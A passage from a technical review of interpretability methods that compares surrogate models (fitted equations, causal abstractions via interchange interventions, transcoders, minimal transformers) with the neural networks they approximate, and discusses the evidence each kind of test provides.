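A fitted equation can be more useful than the network it came from. Tan and colleagues trained a small network on one trajectory of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, and replaced its central part with three equations. On a later stretch of the same trajectory, the replacement nearly doubled the mean squared error, from 8.2 to 15.7. On 200 trajectories with new starting points, the equations predicted much better than the network did. This makes them useful for studying the Lorenz system, but they don't capture how the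 network fails.

### Formulas on frozen embeddings

*From Embeddings to Equations* (Khorshidi, Yazdanjue and colleagues, 2025) uses genetic programming, which PySR also uses, to build classifiers on top of pretrained transformers. One task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. ModernBERT, a frozen text model, turns each review into 768 numbers. The search then finds a formula for each class that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides some of these numbers.

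The final formulas for film reviews use 31 of the 768 numbers and have an F1 of 0.979. For handwritten digits, ten formulas use 17 of the 1,024 numbers from an image model. The reported scores for matching images with captions, an F1 of 0.991 and an AUC of 0.933, cannot both be right, because with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, such a high F1 implies an AUC of at least about 0.98.

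The formulas explain only the last step, from the transformer's output numbers to a label. Those numbers have no known meaning, and the transformer that produces them remains entirely unexplained. Khorshidi and colleagues fitted the formulas to the correct labels. Because there was no original classifier for the formulas to match, their F1 measures accuracy rather than fidelity.

### Changing the model or approximating it

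A constraint can determine which algorithm a network learns. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally copies the previous number with a pointer. A feed-forward network then adds the difference if the current number is larger. When Zhang and colleagues removed the feed-forward networks, attention heads learned to point directly to the larger number. Both programs are correct, but finding out what an ordinary transformer does with the same data requires studying that transformer, as Huang and colleagues do.

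Wrapping keeps the original model, but the equation can depend on the inputs recorded. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues in which transformers trained on planetary orbits predicted them accurately. Symbolic regression on those predictions gave different force laws for different samples, and none was Newton's law of gravitation.

The two approaches can also work together. Tan and colleagues used networks that passed messages between pairs of particles. With 100 numbers per message, symbolic regression found the right form of the force for four of the eight messages they examined. With only two numbers per message, it did so for all eight. The networks' test errors were within about 5% of each other for three of the four forces, and the constrained network was more accurate for the fourth. The mild constraint therefore made the network much easier to read with almost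 no loss of accuracy. But Tan and colleagues could choose the limit of two only because they knew that the forces act in two dimensions. They got similar results without setting this limit in advance, by gradually removing the message entries that varied least, although their procedure still stopped at two entries.

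## Whether matching outputs shows the same mechanism

An equation or program can match a network's outputs perfectly and still have the wrong labels, because different computations can produce the same outputs. Two earlier cases show signs of this problem. The program that best matched one of Hayes and colleagues' attention heads was usually written for a different head, and Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket heads agreed with the original on familiar strings but not on new ones. Testing on more varied inputs can expose disagreements like the one Friedman and colleagues found, but it cannot distinguish between two computations that agree on every possible input.

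### Many attention patterns for one bracket rule

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, prove that this happens in transformers that predict the next bracket in a nested string. "Myopic" methods examine one part of a network in isolation. Earlier work had found attention heads that attend from a closing bracket to the last opening bracket still open, as Friedman and colleagues' second head does. Wen and colleagues show that a network can solve the task with a head that does not attend this way.

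Their main theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Layer normalization then rescales the second head's output to a fixed length. If such a network predicts optimally on strings of every length, each finished pair of brackets must cancel out in the head's output:

$$e^{S(q,\text{open})}\,v_{\text{open}}+e^{S(q,\text{close})}\,v_{\text{close}}=0$$

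Here $q$ is the current bracket, $S$ is the attention score, and $v_{\text{open}}$ and $v_{\text{close}}$ are the values of the two brackets in the pair, after normalization subtracts their means. The two values must point in opposite directions, and the gap between the two scores must be the same for every $q$, but many different scores and values meet these conditions.

Take the string `([]` after a start marker. Let $s$ be the value of the marker and $p$ the value of `(`, and let `[` and `]` have the values $v$ and $-v$. Three very different attention patterns all satisfy the condition:

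| Attention on the marker, `(`, `[` and `]` | Head's output before rescaling |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | $0.25\,s+0.25\,p$ |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.40, 0.40 | $0.10\,s+0.10\,p$ |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | $0.01\,s+0.97\,p$ |

After rescaling, the first two outputs are identical. In all three, `(` is the only bracket left, so a feed-forward layer can determine that the next closing bracket must be `)`. Someone who saw only the second pattern would conclude that the head's function is to find the pair that has just closed, but that pair is the only part of the string that doesn't affect the answer.

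The proof that pairs must cancel resembles the pumping lemma, a standard tool for showing what simple machines cannot recognize:

1. Take a string whose next closing bracket depends on an earlier bracket that is still open, and insert $\beta$ finished pairs. The correct answer stays the same.
2. Suppose each pair leaves a remainder $r$ in the head's output. The output is then $u+\beta r$, where $u$ comes from the rest of the string.
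3. Rescaled to a fixed length, this approaches the direction of $r$ as $\beta$ grows, and $u$ has less and less influence.
4. But $r$ depends only on the inserted pair and the last bracket, so the network would give the same prediction whichever bracket was still open. The remainder must therefore be zero.

Wen and colleagues also prove the converse, that cancellation is enough for optimal prediction if the embeddings are suitable and the feed-forward network is large enough. Equal attention to every token meets the cancellation condition, and networks that they restricted to equal attention reached over 99% accuracy.

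A second version of the theorem covers networks that are only nearly optimal on strings of length $N$. The remainder from each pair must then shrink in proportion to $1/N$, relative to the rest of the output. However, the theorem's standard for "nearly optimal" is extremely strict. For two bracket types nested up to four deep, the shortest strings it covers have 33 brackets, and the loss on them must be below about $2\times10^{-40}$. This version therefore has little bearing on networks that people train in practice.

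The training experiments are more relevant to practice. Wen and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer networks from 40 random starting points on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. The networks were at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns differed widely. On one 16-bracket string, the squared difference between two networks' patterns averaged 2.20, compared with 2.85 for patterns drawn at random. When the researchers fixed the first layer to the form used in the theorem, the average fell to 0.24. Training the second layer freely therefore did not by itself make networks from different starting points diverge much, although their patterns still changed with the learning rate and the choice of embedding.

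These results rule out inferring a network's algorithm from its attention patterns alone, but they leave open accounts that also cover the values and the later layers. Wen and colleagues say their findings do not contradict work that traces whole circuits. The theorem also supplies a readable statement about every optimal network in its class, that finished pairs of brackets cancel. Anyone can test this by adding finished pairs to a string and checking whether the predictions change. When Wen and colleagues penalized such changes during training, accuracy improved on strings of 400 to 500 brackets.

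They prove a similar result for weights. For any one weight matrix in a large enough random transformer, setting other weights to zero can almost always produce two networks that have the same weights in that matrix but compute different functions. This is a reason not to interpret a single matrix on its own, but Huang and colleagues' translation into RASP multiplies the matrices together and so does not depend on any one of them.

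### Swapping one variable at a time

Comparing mechanisms requires changing something inside both systems. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a test called an interchange intervention. The test needs an alignment, which states where in the original model each of the surrogate's variables is supposed to be.

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
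2. Run both systems on the source. Record one of the surrogate's variables and the aligned part of the original.
3. Run both systems on the base, but replace that variable and its counterpart with the recorded values.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they do. With $g$ for the surrogate, $f$ for the original's final answer, $V$ for the variable and $H$ for its counterpart, it is

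$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbb{1}\left[\,g_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)=f_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(b)\,\right]$$

where $b$ and $s$ run over all $n$ inputs. If the accuracy is 100% for every variable, the surrogate is a causal abstraction of the original: a change to one of its variables has the same effect as the corresponding change inside the network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network for the logical operation AND. It reads two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and computes

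$$h_1=0.45a+0.05b\qquad h_2=0.05a+0.5b$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1+h_2$ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs, $a$ and $b$, are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network always correctly reports whether both are 1. The surrogate is a program that stores $a$ in one variable and $b$ in another and returns "true" if both are 1. The alignment maps $h_1$ to the first variable and $h_2$ to the second.

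Swapping the first variable from the source $(1,0)$ into the base $(0,1)$ gives the surrogate a 1 from each input, so it returns "true". The network has $h_1=0.45$ from the source and $h_2=0.5$ from the base, which sum to 0.95, so it returns "false".

The 16 combinations of base and source, with two variables to swap, give 32 interventions. The surrogate and the network return different outputs on six of them, for an accuracy of 81.25%. But a network that always returned "false" would score 75%, because the surrogate returns "false" in 24 of the 32 cases. In the eight cases where the surrogate returns "true", the network does so only twice, and both times the base and the source are $(1,1)$, so the swap changes nothing. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that if base and source are always the same input, the measure reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs. A useful test therefore needs many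 swaps that should change the answer.

A single training step that rewarded agreement after a swap raised the score to 100% without changing any of the network's normal answers. The labels are therefore true only of the retrained network.

A low score can also mean that the alignment is wrong. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give another AND network, with $h_1=0.94a-0.34b$ and $h_2=0.34a+0.94b$. It also always gives the right output but fails the test when they swap $h_1$ or $h_2$ separately. Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, and every swap succeeds once the internal values are rotated back. Their method, distributed alignment search, finds such rotations by gradient descent.

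The first AND network would also pass the swap test after a linear change of coordinates, because $a$ and $b$ can be recovered exactly from $h_1$ and $h_2$. But the swap then has the same effect as running the network on a different input, so we learn almost nothing from a perfect score beyond the fact that the network's answers are right. The test is more informative when the variable is something the network has to compute.

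### Perfect scores for incompatible accounts

Two larger experiments in the 2023 paper use variables of this kind. In one, a network receives four items $w,x,y,z$ and determines whether the statements $w=x$ and $y=z$ are both true or both false. The surrogate computes the two equalities, then compares them. In the other, a language model determines whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The surrogate's variable is whether the word in the first sentence implies the word that replaces it in the second, as "dog" implies "mammal".

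Interchange accuracy was 100% in both experiments, but Geiger and colleagues reject the implication label in the second because they could split the supposed variable into separate representations of the two words. Swapping in both words from the source also brings in their relation, so the output is correct even though that part of the network does not store the relation. They could not split the equality variables in the first experiment this way, which supports the equality label.

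Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) looked for such ambiguity systematically. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute XOR as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these procedures have different intermediate variables. The network was small enough that they could try every subset of neurons. They tested two candidate algorithms, and both reached 100% interchange accuracy, each in several locations. Many subnetworks also computed XOR perfectly on their own.

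The test becomes meaningless if the alignment can be arbitrarily complicated. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, such an alignment can match any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. If different inputs produce different internal states, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the state, compute the surrogate's variables itself, and choose a new state that leads to the required output, even if the network never computes those variables.

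Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% even for models with random weights. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. The map's complexity is therefore informative in addition to the score, and running the same search on an untrained network is a useful control. Restricting the map to rotations or other linear functions avoids the trivial perfect score, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues point out that some networks do not.

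### Sparse replacements for parts of language models

For large language models, the most common surrogates of internal computation are transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates a feed-forward layer. From the layer's input $x$ it computes

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x+b_{\text{in}})\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}}$$

where $\hat y$ approximates the layer's output. As in a sparse autoencoder, almost all entries of $z$ are zero for any one token, and researchers try to label each entry, or feature, with a concept. In a cross-layer transcoder, the kind that Ameisen and colleagues used in their replacement model, each feature can also write to later layers.

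*Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term "the proxy fidelity problem" for the question of whether a replacement network has learned the original's mechanisms. It recommends using interchange interventions, with the transcoder's features as the variables, to test replacements and to train better ones.

Published fidelity scores depend heavily on how much of the model researchers replace. According to *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), replacing one feed-forward layer in GPT-2 with a transcoder raised the loss by 0.0035, or perplexity by about 0.35%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every feed-forward layer, their model gave the same top token as the original only half the time. These figures come from different models and measures, but small errors in many layers can add up. According to the review, researchers measured the fidelity of cross-layer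 transcoders on short texts like those used to train them.

Most of these surrogates do not replace attention. To analyze a single prompt, researchers usually run the original model first, then hold its attention patterns and normalization factors fixed. The analysis can then explain what happens given where the heads attend, but not why they attend there. If changing a feature would redirect attention in the original model, the surrogate does not reproduce that effect.

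Some researchers also replace attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a replacement layer that has many more heads than the original, only a few of which are active for any token. Each head writes along a single direction. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses Lorsa together with transcoders and reports that every replacement explains more than 60% of the variance in the output of the layer it replaces. This figure measures how well the replacements reconstruct internal vectors, not whether the model would still choose the same moves with them in place.

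Surrogates can rank in opposite orders depending on whether they are judged by reconstruction or by behavior. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found this for Gemma 3 4B. They compared transcoders with a much simpler surrogate that keeps the feed-forward layer's own neurons but sets all except the most active to zero. The simpler surrogate did badly until they added a trained linear correction. With the correction, it had a lower KL divergence from the original model than the transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. The comparison somewhat favors the simpler surrogate, because KL divergence was one of the quantities the correction was trained to reduce. Even so, the result suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

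In 13 public transcoders, many features closely matched a single neuron in the original model, in both what they read and what they write. These "neuron features" accounted for about half of all feature activity in later layers, but much less in early ones. One test compared Jacobians, which describe how a layer's output responds to tiny changes in its input. Transcoders matched the original layer mainly through their neuron features. Like an interchange intervention, this test applies the same change to both systems.

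The other features were less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders with about 32,000 features from a different random seed, about 9,800 features reappeared, 7,600 of them neuron features. With a million features, 22,000 reappeared, and slightly less than half were neuron features. Wide transcoders therefore have some stable features that match no single neuron, but these are only about 1% of the total.

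The transcoders were more readable than the neurons. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the feature that best detected the phrase and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. It did in 75.6% of cases for transcoders and almost never for neurons. So a feature can have a clear label even when there is little evidence that the original layer computes it.

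Interventions on the original model can help test whether a transcoder shares its mechanism. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to change a feature's activation from $z$ to $z'$ and add $W_{\text{out}}(z'-z)$ to the original layer's output. If the model's answer changes in the way the feature's label implies, later layers respond to the added direction as expected. But this only tests what happens after the feature's contribution enters the network, not whether the original layer produces that contribution under the conditions the transcoder describes.

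### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

A surrogate also has to be readable, and researchers have usually judged this by eye or by counting lines and coefficients. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested readability directly in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. They had Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, describe a network in at most 200 words, and then had a fresh session of the same model try to rebuild the network from only the description and the task.

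The networks were transformers that an AI agent wrote by setting the weights in code, with no training allowed. They are not surrogates, because they were not distilled from trained networks and have no original model to match. One of them finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing them with their difference and the smaller number. Starting from 12 and 8, the pairs are (4, 8), (4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, 0), so the answer is 4. A block of three units performs one step, and the network repeats it 1,000 times.

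| | Rebuilt from the description | Control without a description |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 13 algorithmic tasks | 100% | not stated |
| Size relative to the original, same tasks | 1.74 times | 2,043 times |
| Correlation with the original's predictions, 4 language tasks | 0.74 | 0.51 |

On the language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, the rebuilt networks lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy.

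Perfect accuracy on the algorithmic tasks is weak evidence that the description conveyed the design, because the agent had already solved all 13 tasks without any description. Network size is better evidence. The smallest networks that solved these tasks had a median of 166 parameters. At that median, the size ratios correspond to about 290 parameters with the description and 340,000 for the control without it. However, the agent had spent most of its search shrinking the original networks, so the control may be large mainly because it did not benefit from that work.

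In the language tasks, a short description leaves out much of the network. The best network for film reviews contains 1,515 handwritten word patterns, far too many to list in 200 words. A version rebuilt from the description can follow the same plan, including a rule that reverses positive words after a negation, but most of its vocabulary has to come from outside the description. This probably explains why the correlation is well below 1.

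The same language model wrote and read the descriptions, so they may rely on knowledge that a human reader lacks. Mehta and colleagues' test could also be applied to a surrogate of a trained network, but it would show only that the description conveys how the surrogate works, so a short, clear description of the wrong mechanism would pass.

### A network small enough to draw

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, trained their network in the ordinary way but made it small enough to plot. It has one layer and one attention head, and every embedding, query, key and value has just two entries, so a flat plot shows each one in full. (The feed-forward layer is larger, with 32 hidden units.) Friedman and colleagues also plotted keys and queries in two or three dimensions, but had to discard the rest of each vector.

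The network reads the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, up to eight tokens at a time. After each plus sign, it has to output the most recent even number. After 20,000 training steps, it was almost always right. Mahajne and Moldwin read its plots as a procedure with six steps:

1. Turn each token and its position into a point. Even numbers, odd numbers and the plus sign occupy separate regions.
2. Give the plus sign a query that is far from those of the numbers.
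3. Match this query to the keys of even numbers, with higher scores for later positions.
4. Copy the value of the best match.
5. Add this value to the plus sign's own point, which moves it into a region for one particular even number.
6. Output that number.

For the sequence 4, 1, +, 4, 6, 9, 5, +, the last plus sign attends mostly to the 6. Adding the 6's value moves the plus sign's point into the region where 6 is the most likely prediction.

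The reading is unusually complete, with plots of the head's scores for every combination of token and position and a map of what the feed-forward and output layers predict from each point in the plane. But Mahajne and Moldwin did not write the six steps as a program, substitute it for any part of the network or compare its answers with the network's remaining errors. They also did not intervene on the quantities they labeled. One could test the third step by giving the 6 the key it would have at position 0. If that part of the key encodes how recent a number is, the last plus sign should then attend mostly to the second 4, and the network should predict 4.

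Mahajne and Moldwin acknowledge that they analyzed one network from one random seed. Attention patterns in Wen and colleagues' bracket networks varied greatly between seeds, so a second network trained on the plus-sign task might need a different description. Training takes 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop, so this is easy to check by training more networks.
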